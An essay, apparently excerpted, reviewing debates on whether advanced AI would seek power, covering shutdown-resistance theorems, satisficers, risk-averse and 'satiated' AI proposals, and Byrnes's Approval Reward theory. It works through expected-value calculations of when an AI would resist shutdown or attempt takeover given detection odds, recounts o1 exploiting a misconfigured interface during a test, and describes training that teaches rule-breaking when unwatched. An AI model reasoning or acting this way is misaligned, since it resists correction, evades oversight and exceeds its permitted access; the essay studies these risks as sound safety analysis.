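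He illustrates the gap with money, which would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of us find the idea unappealing.

Thorstad uses the bank example to show that the pessimists still have to establish that an AI's other values won't outweigh the benefits of power, which is the fifth premise again. The counter-charge would apply if he were arguing that an AI will have scruples because he has them, but he isn't. Pointing out that his scruples are human doesn't show that an AI will have none.

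Pessimists usually reply that designers will probably fail to give an AI exactly the right goals. Thorstad agrees that this is likely and that some errors may go undetected. But small errors can be harmless, as with an AI that slightly overvalues green tea. To be dangerous, the errors would have to be so large that the AI hardly minded disempowering humanity, or wanted something else enough to do it anyway.

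Thorstad thinks that capable systems are unlikely to make errors this large. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumors in order to run medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it on the grounds that the aim was to save lives, not to cause needless harm. This answer is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence that a more powerful system would try to avoid such harm.

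Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave. Suppose the agent must settle in one of five states, including shutdown. If we shuffle the five rewards in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the shuffles. In this sense, "most" ways of assigning the rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

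Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states and there are four others, shuffling the rewards among them puts the highest reward in Dreamland five times out of six. By the same reasoning as the original argument, most agents would go there, and the danger would be easy to fix. If we object that a clever agent would see that the twenty states are much the same, then we can't predict what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument fails too.

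This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't apply to Russell's coffee robot. Russell starts with a robot that wants to deliver coffee, rather than counting possible rewards, and the robot can't deliver coffee in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. Thorstad's criticism therefore leaves the pessimist to argue from particular goals and to give reasons for thinking that training will produce them. Thorstad claims to have shown only that the leading arguments for catastrophe don't justify their conclusion, not that advanced AI is safe.

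### Goals that wait for instructions

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry challenges the first premise by proposing that an AI's goals should always give way to further instructions. He suggests that designers could add a rule that sets the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown or reprogramming in any way. He also remarks that pursuing a cup of coffee at the expense of everything else would be "stupid" by most standards of intelligence. He is right about those standards, but a machine could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's narrower sense and still care only about coffee.

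The proposed rule needs revision. Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and nothing before then, and people come to switch it off halfway through. If it lets them, it gets 0. If it resists and they notice, it also gets 0, so the penalty doesn't deter it. If it has a 10% chance of resisting unnoticed and finishing the task, resisting has an expected reward of 0.1, so it should resist.

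Designers could set the penalty at −1 instead. Resistance would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the machine should comply. But it should comply only while its chance of escaping notice is below 50%, so its restraint is still enforced. To get obedience that doesn't depend on detection, designers would have to make the machine object to resisting or be indifferent to being switched off. Boudry wants indifference, which the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't rule out, because Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to a machine whose goal lapses on command.

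Boudry accepts that natural selection could give an AI a drive for self-preservation, but denies that complex, long-range objectives are enough to produce one. If an objective is both long-range and unconditional, however, the argument about the chess robot applies, whether or not we call the result a drive.

### Which systems will people build?

Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different machines. Some systems have no lasting goals. An ordinary chess program picks good moves, but *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that its algorithm has no meaning outside the search space that people defined for it. None of the moves it can choose would get it more computers. Omohundro's chess robot is very different because its model of the world includes tutors, money and its own off switch. Neither aggression nor restraint can be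 derived for the ordinary program, so it makes little sense to ask which is easier to derive.

Other systems have limited goals, such as fetching one coffee or one quart of milk. They may have a reason to resist interruption, but only until they finish, and a long campaign for power would usually delay them. The danger comes from cheap and quick measures, like pressing Russell's button. (Whether a goal that can be fully satisfied keeps an AI modest is a harder question than it appears.)

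For a system with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, more resources always help, no amount of success finishes the job, and people remain a possible obstacle as long as they can interfere. The pessimists' claim that aggression is easier to derive than restraint is strongest for such systems, so much of its importance depends on whether anyone will build one.

The usual reason to expect AI agents with goals is economic. Tarsney doubts that every capable AI must be such an agent, but he thinks people will choose to make AI more agentic because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labor. Developers can already put a language model inside a larger system that takes an objective from the user, draws up a plan and carries it out. Carlsmith's argument for existential risk, as Thorstad presents it, also includes the premise that there will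 be strong incentives to build powerful agents.

These are good reasons to expect agents that work for a long time with little supervision, but weaker reasons to expect agents with open-ended goals. A company that wants an AI to manage its warehouses for ten years also wants to be able to give it new instructions in the second year, so an AI that resists them is a bad product. Similarly, an employer can get years of useful work from someone whose only goal is to do what the job currently requires.

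In the 2019 debate, Russell pointed out that the textbook approach to AI gives a machine a fixed objective, and that the companies using it may be pursuing another one, profit. Richard Mallah added that there is strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. These points make it hard to believe that no developer will choose open-ended goals, though they don't show that most will.

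Developers might also produce an open-ended goal by accident. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as it could in places with many trees, and then deforested places with fewer. In both cases, training produced a cruder goal than the designers intended, without the natural stopping point. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that broad training makes such mistakes rarer. This may well be true, but a mistake that is rare in training could still matter a great deal in a system trusted with real power.

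Bengio also said in the 2019 debate that a single person might release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed for power. Good design by everyone else would not prevent that. But how much harm such an AI could do depends on the strength of those around it, and Bengio suggested not letting any person, company or AI become too powerful. In the earlier example, this would keep *q* above one half even for an AI that cares about nobody.

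## Could a capable AI be content with little?

An AI that cared about nobody might still leave people alone if it wanted very little. Wanting little is not an especially human trait. We can predict that a thermostat will stop heating once the room is warm without attributing human moderation to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI would almost certainly want more than it had, and that even if it were content at first, it would not stay content. An optimist can accept much of this and reply that an AI with nearly everything it wants would be foolish to risk what it has.

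### One preference that is never satisfied

A *satiable preference* is one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of oxygen in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement to their book. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't keep stockpiling canisters. Most people would, however, take more wealth, more acclaim or a better world if these came easily. Someone who wants both oxygen and a better world therefore has an insatiable set of preferences overall.

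Suppose an AI has 100 preferences and judges a situation by adding up how well it satisfies each one. The energy from one nuclear power station is enough to fully satisfy 99 of them, but more energy always satisfies the last one slightly better. More energy therefore always raises the total, so the AI would prefer the Sun's whole output to that of one power station.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely they are to include one that can't be satiated. If each of 50 preferences independently had a 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them were satiable would be only about 8%. This calculation assumes the preferences are independent, but whatever limits one might limit the others too. In a review of the book, Carlsmith also doubts that an AI must have many different preferences, since it might care only about something closely tied to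 the reward it received in training.

Even one simple goal can lead an AI to use unlimited resources. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could do so in an afternoon, but it could never be completely certain that the car was red. It might therefore keep building better instruments to raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% and beyond. It might also build ever stronger defences in case someone tried to repaint the car.

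*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an online essay from 2011, describes an agent that can stop without being certain it has reached its goal. This agent, a *satisficer*, is content with any plan whose expected value reaches a set level. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its level is 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that wanted only ten paperclips but maximized expected value would keep counting them, because being 91% sure is better than being 90% sure. An agent's contentment can therefore depend on how it chooses as well as on what it wants.

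Satiable preferences don't guarantee that people are safe, either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might need a whole solar system before it was satisfied. It might fear that people would build a rival superintelligence, or it might ruin the Earth simply because its work begins there. People have endangered both species of chimpanzee without hating them. They wanted land and wood, and they could take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land of their own. So for the optimist to be right, an AI's wants have to be small, and it has to be able to meet them without taking anything that people need.

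### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

A satisficer that only needs to reach a level of 9 may not be harmless, because nothing in its goal stops it from exceeding 9. It could reach that level by building a second AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. This is the formal version of the lazy person who creates a hard-working servant. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a lazy AI might even "cure" itself of laziness if changing its own code were easier than doing the job.

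This shows only that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Making ten paperclips and stopping would also be good enough, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which plan it picks. If it picks the easiest one, it will rarely build a superintelligence to do a small job, but it might build one to cure cancer. It would then also have to give that superintelligence the right goal, which is the same problem its own makers had.

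Yudkowsky and Soares give a deeper reason for their prediction in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They claim that "push on reality" in some direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little". A planner that pushes only a little needs some way to tell how much is enough. It also needs a rule against building anything that pushes harder, and another against trying too hard to get the amount exactly right. Training would have to produce all of these parts, and they would have to persist as the AI became more capable and revised itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that penalizing an AI for excessive effort would produce only a "surface patch".

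As evidence, they say that this has been a "recurring lesson" of research on the problem, but they cite none of that research there. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives two examples. One is the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn because it searches for moves that lead to a win. A version that conceded a pawn or two when a win was certain anyway would need extra machinery.

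His other example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a bug in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the string. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model learned from this to notice errors, back up and try another way. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on harder and harder problems will by default make it more tenacious.

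Both examples are good evidence of tenacity, but neither supports the claim that a capable AI will always want more. Stockfish has no goal beyond winning the current game, and o1 needed only one flag.

Yudkowsky also makes a commercial argument that doesn't depend on simplicity. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason not to expect idle AIs, but a company that wants its AI to work hard for customers has no reason to want it to demand a lot for itself.

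The existence of contented people doesn't settle whether a capable AI could be content with little. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has ever offered the universe to the easygoing friend who seems not to want it, so we can't infer much from the friend's lack of interest. He and Soares ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would let a friendly and reliable genie wipe out malaria. Many would presumably say yes, which suggests that they do want large changes but are put off by the effort. But eradicating malaria is about as benign as a large change can be, and the genie removes the effort, so someone could accept that offer and still refuse to take over the world.

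### The price of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's essay answers this with a calculation. Suppose an AI wants to surround the Sun with a shell that captures all its light. Sparing the Earth would mean leaving a hole. The Earth is a disc of radius *r*, about 6.37 million metres, and at its distance *d*, about 149.6 billion metres, sunlight has spread over an entire sphere. The share that the Earth blocks is therefore

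π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

People might not be able to buy the light either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to make a supply of hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country, and from 50 to 45 in the other. But it doesn't follow that the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

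Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Someone who guessed that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that the analogy is narrower. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and even if he threw $77 at things at random until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to hit any particular thing.

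Another reader pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had. That seems more reasonable to people than asking for a gift, because they have strong feelings about property. But an AI that wanted only energy would lose the same amount either way, and assuming that it would care about the difference is the kind of projection that the counter-charge describes.

So the analogy holds, but it establishes less than it seems to. A cheap favour still needs a motive, though at this price the motive could be extremely weak. An AI that put even a billionth of its concern into keeping sunlight on the Earth would leave the hole, and one reader complained that Yudkowsky hadn't answered the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs might care about people a little. (Others worried that an AI that cared a little might keep people as pets, or preserve some distorted version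 of them.)

Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is assuming an AI that wants all the sunlight. One that was content with a few gigawatts would not build the shell. In his scenario, the AI has also already defeated humanity, so it only has to do the work of collecting the sunlight. An AI that still had to defeat humanity would be taking a risk, and a contented AI has more reason than most to avoid risks.

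### What a contented AI stands to lose

Suppose an AI is secure in a situation that it values at 1. If it took over the world, it could reach 1.01, because one of its many preferences is not quite satisfied. If it tried and failed, people would shut it down and it would have 0. Let *p* be the risk of failure. An attempt is worth 1.01(1 − *p*), which is more than 1 only if

*p* < 0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099

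So it should try only if the risk of failure is below about 1%. If a takeover would double what it had, it should accept any risk below 50%.

This AI is insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, since it would always prefer a little more, but that doesn't mean it would do whatever it takes to get more. Shulman (2010) made an early version of this point in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that an AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity would be less likely to succeed if it tried, and would also have less reason to try instead of cooperating.

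The protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. The attempt is worth 0.808 with a 20% risk of failure, about 0.96 with a 5% risk, and about 1.005 with a 0.5% risk. At 0.5% the AI should go ahead, even though its preferences haven't changed. The threshold depends on what people can still prevent, as it does for an AI that is not especially content. It also depends on how secure the AI is. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that people will shut it down even if it behaves, cooperation is worth only 0.95, and it should attempt a takeover whenever the risk of failure is below about 6%.

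*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies deliberately train AIs to be like this. An AI that valued every dollar equally and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if people offered it more than half the universe. The paper recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, for example by the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

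where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. The value *u* keeps rising but never reaches 1. An AI with about $462 would be in the same position as the one above, because all the money in the universe would make it only 1% better off.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay it for cooperating. A promise of $394 is enough for it to cooperate, since 0.51 × *u*(394) is just over 0.5. Spread over time, that is about ten cents a day.

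This is also the best answer to the lazy servant. Such an AI maximizes expected value like any textbook rational agent rather than satisficing, so it has no laziness to cure. If it turned itself into an AI that valued every dollar equally, its new self would accept gambles that are terrible by its current preferences. The paper argues that the AI would therefore keep these preferences after reflecting on them, even though it seems odd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

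The proposal has several limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The proposal fails for an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. And nobody can safely test whether an AI that learned caution from small bets would apply it to a real chance at world domination. The paper reports that in early experiments on language models, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to enormous stakes.

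Current models don't seem to be heading this way by themselves. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was clearly cautious, valuing the gamble at 7.57 sure tokens rather than its average of 10. Later models came closer to the average, and GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't always bring risk neutrality.

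A model that multiplies 20 by one half may be solving what looks like an arithmetic problem, without revealing anything about what it wants for itself. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents. Still, the results suggest that developers who want cautious AIs will have to train for caution.

### Carlsmith's four factors

How much an AI has to lose is only part of its decision. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides the decision to "go rogue", or seek power in ways its developers didn't intend, into four factors:

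- *Satisfaction* is how good the AI's best alternative to going rogue is, by its own standards.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

He illustrates them with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and her salary, and her ambition depends on how much she wants to live as a fugitive with $10 million. Her inhibition includes her dislike of lying and stealing, and her failure aversion includes her fear of prison.

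Nothing in this list requires a human mind. The AI in the example has a satisfaction of 1, an ambition of 1.01 and no inhibition, and failure leaves it with 0. Suppose we add a slight inhibition, so that it counts the actions needed for a takeover as a loss of 0.02. Success is then worth 0.99, and the AI should stay where it is even if it is certain to win. When ambition is this weak, a mild distaste is enough. (An AI that refused on principle would have a very strong inhibition.)

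But some of these factors weaken more than others as an AI gains power. If it can take over very easily and in many different ways, it has little reason to fear failure, and it can look for a method it doesn't mind. An AI that hates lying, for example, might find a way to take over without lying. Its decision then depends on whether it values ruling the world even slightly more than its best alternative, and the single unsatisfied preference becomes decisive.

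Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this extreme case without defending it. They infer that an AI with some ambition would attempt a takeover, which follows only if the AI has almost nothing to lose by trying. He doesn't think this will be true of AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make later systems safe. But he agrees that it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. So he and the pessimists disagree more about how long people can ensure that AIs have much to lose by rebelling than about whether an AI would be perfectly content.

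### Paying an AI what it wants

If contentment deters rebellion, developers could try to make AIs content by giving them what they want. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes this for preferences that take few resources to satisfy. According to the paper, the most likely example is a desire for high scores, which an AI might develop because training rewards them. Developers can easily give the AI high scores. If they don't, it may cheat to get them, and it may eventually decide that the surest way to control its score is to control the people who award it.

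Redwood compares such desires to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. The comparison is only an illustration. Redwood's method doesn't assume that AIs want what people want, so it could work for an AI with desires that no human has ever had. Developers would experiment on many kinds of task to find a cheap reward that the AI finds about as attractive as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and they would honour every offer. Then they would give the AI the reward whenever they didn't catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

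An AI with only easily satisfied preferences should then rebel only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that developers will keep satisfying them. If it is certain they will, it needs a chance above 99%. If it is only 80% confident, a chance of just over 79% is enough, so breaking promises to the AI would give it more reason to rebel.

Redwood also sees a benefit for work that people can't easily check. An AI that wants high scores may do sloppy safety research if sloppy research scores well. If it already had the high score it wanted, any desire it had to help might have more influence on its work.

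There may not be any such desire, though. If 90% of an AI's motivation came from easily satisfied preferences and 10% from a wish for power, then once the easy ones were satisfied, the wish for power would drive most of its behavior. A satisfied AI might also put in less effort. Developers could train it to try harder, but Redwood worries that this would make it harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher salary. That would be a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that an AI useful for hard problems won't stay lazy.

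Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest practical difficulty. In Redwood's test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received a draft of the proposal and a history question, along with a choice between a $50 donation to a charity, plus $5 for a good answer, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and declined both options in another. It generally denied having preferences of this kind. Two trials are too few to establish whether that was true, and a summary of the model's reasoning suggests it may have considered such preferences shameful.

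Redwood doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity would be almost certain to succeed if it tried to take over, and even a well-paid one might do so to make sure the payments never stopped.

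## What restrains humans, and must a machine have the same thing?

Most people pass up chances to gain by lying, stealing or breaking promises. The counter-charge depends on the assumption that they do so for a reason that a machine would not acquire just by becoming capable. If people held back only because they could foresee the consequences, any good planner in their position would hold back too, and an optimist who expected this would not be projecting. So we need to know what restrains people, and the main candidates are fear of others, lack of power, upbringing and social instincts.

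### Fear, weakness and upbringing

Fear and weakness could restrain a machine as well as a person, but only while others could stop it. If nothing else restrained people, their good behavior would tell us little about how a very powerful machine would behave.

Byrnes argues that people must have another kind of restraint. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), he imagines a society in which everyone breaks the rules whenever they would benefit. Someone with a burglar alarm would have to wonder whether the installer was a burglar, and whether the people who recommended the installer were accomplices. Those with access to weapons could agree to stop paying taxes and raise everyone else's. Punishment couldn't keep order, because the police and judges would also be looking for ways to cheat. Byrnes concludes that real institutions have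 a chance against the roughly 1% of people who lack this restraint because the other 99% value following and enforcing norms for the norms' own sake. He adds that a good constitution doesn't make a deeply corrupt country work like Switzerland.

The 99% is a guess, and selfish people can keep one another in check to some extent, as traders do when they depend on repeat customers. But it is hard to believe that fear alone restrains people when those who are supposed to inspire it need restraining too.

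Upbringing clearly matters, since children in different places learn different rules. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a human "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning the local rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval act as reward and punishment, and have passed on norms this way since early in human history. But approval can teach only a learner who likes getting it. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes writes that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others accidentally taught them to fake empathy better.

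Children also choose whom to learn from. Byrnes remarks that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds. If he is right, people learn the rules from their upbringing, but an instinct makes them care about following them. A good upbringing might then teach a machine a great deal about human morality without making it moral.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes calls the instinct *Approval Reward*. He thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to favor whatever has brought it reward. Evolution built in a reward function that makes pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good. Byrnes proposes that this function also makes us feel good when people who matter to us feel good about us, and bad when they feel bad about us.

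The signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that if Zoe looks you in the eye, your brain briefly registers how she seems to feel. If you regard her as a friend, her pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant. The effect is larger if the encounter feels important, as it might if she were your boss. Because people who make eye contact with you are usually thinking about you, you learn to want them to be pleased *with you*, not just pleased.

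Thoughts of people who are absent then come to trigger the signal too. Byrnes explains how in *Social drives 1* (2025), using the fear of spiders. Evolution could give the brain a crude detector for a spider in view, but not for one you merely know is behind you. The part of the brain that issues the unpleasant signal learns to respond to the thought of a spider as well. Otherwise, you would feel better as soon as you closed your eyes, and you would learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes thinks this part of the brain learns in the same way to respond to the thought of Zoe's approval or disapproval.

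A person can therefore feel a little of the reward by imagining what friends and heroes would think. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes suggests that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that it is much of what we call pride. This imagined reward also makes people want to follow norms when they are alone.

A robot's owner might hope to produce the same result by secretly pressing a reward button whenever she noticed the robot following the rules. She would keep the button hidden because a robot that could see it might want it pressed and try to seize it. Byrnes predicts that secret rewards would instead teach the robot to want her to notice it following the rules.

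A variant with penalties shows why. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for finishing a job quickly by breaking a safety rule, but loses 5 if its owner sees. She sees half of all violations. If the robot can't tell when she is watching, breaking the rule is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = −1.5

on average, so it learns to obey. If it can tell, it gets the most reward by obeying when she is watching and breaking the rule when she isn't. Her rewards and penalties depend only on what she sees, so they can't favor a robot that respects the rule over a robot that respects it in front of her.

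Catching the robot more often may not solve this. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes compares such a machine to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the gate is open and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners abroad. We would expect him to leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not teach him that escaping is bad.

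An optimist could reply that "follow the rules" is a simpler lesson than "follow the rules unless nobody will know", so training might produce it anyway. Byrnes answers that game-playing programs can already learn exceptions of this kind, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He admits that his argument isn't airtight, because training doesn't always find the strategy that earns the most reward. But it does show that good behavior under observation is weak evidence of a conscience. Unlike the robot's owner, the human brain's reward function responds to thoughts, so a person who is merely planning to cheat a friend can already feel bad about it.

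### Deference, planning and using people

Byrnes traces six common intuitions to Approval Reward. Three of them concern restraint.

People find it natural to defer to those they are helping. Christiano has said that if the creatures we were trying to help really disliked our way of helping them, normal people would say we should try something else. Byrnes agrees that they would, and attributes this to Approval Reward. He distinguishes it from *Sympathy Reward*, a related signal that makes us want our friends to be happy whether or not they are thinking about us. He argues that sympathy alone would give us some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. We mostly don't want to because we also care what she would think of it. A machine with human sympathy but no wish for human approval might therefore be kind and still override people's objections.

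People also find ruthless planning rare and suspicious. Everyone makes long-range plans. An 18-year-old may take a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later, but Byrnes thinks something must make the class attractive now, almost always pride in being on the way to an admired career. Likewise, someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about it, or at least imagining it. When a plan's early steps win no approval, people suspect a hidden motive. Byrnes gives the example of someone who takes a highly paid job to give the money away. Most people who hear of this assume the donor really wants the salary and status. He notices the same suspicion in fiction, where clever, unconventional plans usually belong to the villain.

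"Almost always" seems too strong. People also save because they fear poverty, and some tell nobody about it. But the intuition doesn't depend on the whole theory. If most of the planners we know are held back by what others would think, we will find it hard to picture one that isn't, and we may mistake its lack of scruples for a flaw in its intelligence. The chemistry student still has to work out that the class leads to medical school, and a machine could do that reasoning without any pride.

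Finally, people find it abnormal to treat others as objects. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man named Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue leads to it and that nobody minds him standing there. These facts might be useful, but they wouldn't make the observer want to join the queue or want Ahmed to get his ice cream. Most people can't watch him so neutrally. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or they notice whether the queue is a cool place to be.

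Understanding Ahmed's mind wouldn't by itself produce such feelings, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking. Byrnes argues that any mind takes the cold view of Ahmed by default, and that evolution added concern for him to ours. This is persuasive about concern, but a machine that didn't care about Ahmed would still need a reason to use him.

### How good is the evidence?

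Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain. There is good evidence that people find social approval rewarding, much as they do food or money, but much less evidence that the circuit Byrnes describes exists. He places it in small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that nobody has yet identified. He is less confident about the later parts of his account, and calls his descriptions of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the theory as a sketch.

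Animal experiments give it some indirect support. The Society for Neuroscience's *Inside Neuroscience* reports that Harvard researchers found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that are active when a mouse is isolated and go quiet when it rejoins other mice. Activating them made mice that were already socializing do so more. So the hypothalamus seems to contain a drive for company, though wanting company isn't the same as wanting to be admired.

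Byrnes also cites experiments with rats. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and in another they freed trapped rats, but only ones they were friendly towards. He concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain these results, because rats might just find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

Some human behavior is also hard for the theory to explain. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for admiration, people who have a lot of one should have a lot of the other, but Byrnes's own impression is that the two vary fairly independently. He suggests that people learn different things from the circuit depending on when it fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want admiration. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, and Byrnes says he hasn't checked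 the prediction he draws from it.

A reader also objected that approval can explain why people punish rule-breakers once everyone knows that punishing wins approval, but not how the custom began. Byrnes accepted the criticism and suggested that the custom began with ordinary anger at people who get in one's way.

The counter-charge could hold even if Byrnes's circuit doesn't exist. It requires only the weaker claim that people have some evolved motive to care about others or their opinions, and that intelligence alone doesn't supply it. Psychopaths support that claim, since they can be highly intelligent and still care little about others. Byrnes's theory matters more to people who want to build such a motive into a machine, because they would need to know how it works.

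### When nobody can object

Human restraint may also be weaker than the optimist's argument requires. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward still has some effect when people are sure nobody will find out. The thought of betraying a friend can feel bad even if the friend will never know, just as a person may stay nervous near a giant spider sealed in a box. But he says this may be only "a very small thumb on the scale", and he is confident of this effect only in the short term.

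Both of Byrnes's social rewards are easy to switch off. Sympathy fades if we ignore someone, convince ourselves that they are doing fine, or see them as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person. Sympathy even gives us a reason to do these things, because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about. Byrnes gives the example of indifference to the suffering of slaves. Slave-owners had close to unchecked power over other people, and it isn't plausible that they were all psychopaths. Many presumably cared a great deal about what their neighbours thought, but the neighbours often owned slaves too.

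Disapproval is just as easy to avoid. Someone whose friends dislike what they are doing can find new friends, and powerful people can do this more easily than most. Byrnes thinks this is partly why they end up surrounded by flatterers. The people around them also become more flattering, because approval from an important person is especially rewarding. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but he has felt a strong pull to please the famous people he has met.

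An imagined critic is no more secure as a restraint, because a person may be able to replace it. One reader described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character they chose. They wrote that they had been "pathologically selfless" before, and afterwards began to feel proud of things they did for their own benefit. This is one person's account of their own mind, but a machine that could edit its own code might make the same change much more easily.

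These are mostly everyday observations rather than controlled studies, and they don't show that power always destroys restraint, since some very powerful people do hold back. But the observations weaken both the optimist's premise and the inference from it. The considerate people we know mostly live among others who can criticize, punish or abandon them. A machine that nobody could stop would be in the position of an absolute ruler, so even a perfect copy of ordinary human restraint might not be enough. It would also matter whose approval the machine wanted. If it came to regard people as a 13-year-old regards 40-year-olds, it might care only about the opinions of other machines.

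### Does safe conduct need a human cause?

Engineers might still try to give machines something like Approval Reward. Byrnes is interested in this but doesn't know whether it would work. Nobody knows how to write the code, and a machine would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. He expects that AIs built mainly on reinforcement learning will have no such motive unless programmers add it. (Language models, which learn from human text, may be different.)

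Carlsmith thinks a machine could be safe without what restrains humans. He argues that we need AIs that follow instructions and reject options for seizing power, even if we wouldn't be happy to see them impose their vision of the future on the world. AIs can behave this way for reasons no human has.

The motives he has in mind apply to actions rather than results. An AI that rejects lying in this way checks whether what it is about to do is a lie and, if so, doesn't do it. It isn't trying to minimize the number of lies, so it would refuse to tell one today even if refusing meant that it would tell five later. Such an AI can still pursue a long-term goal, such as making money for its owner over ten years, but it does so because it was instructed to, and it drops any plan that involves lying.

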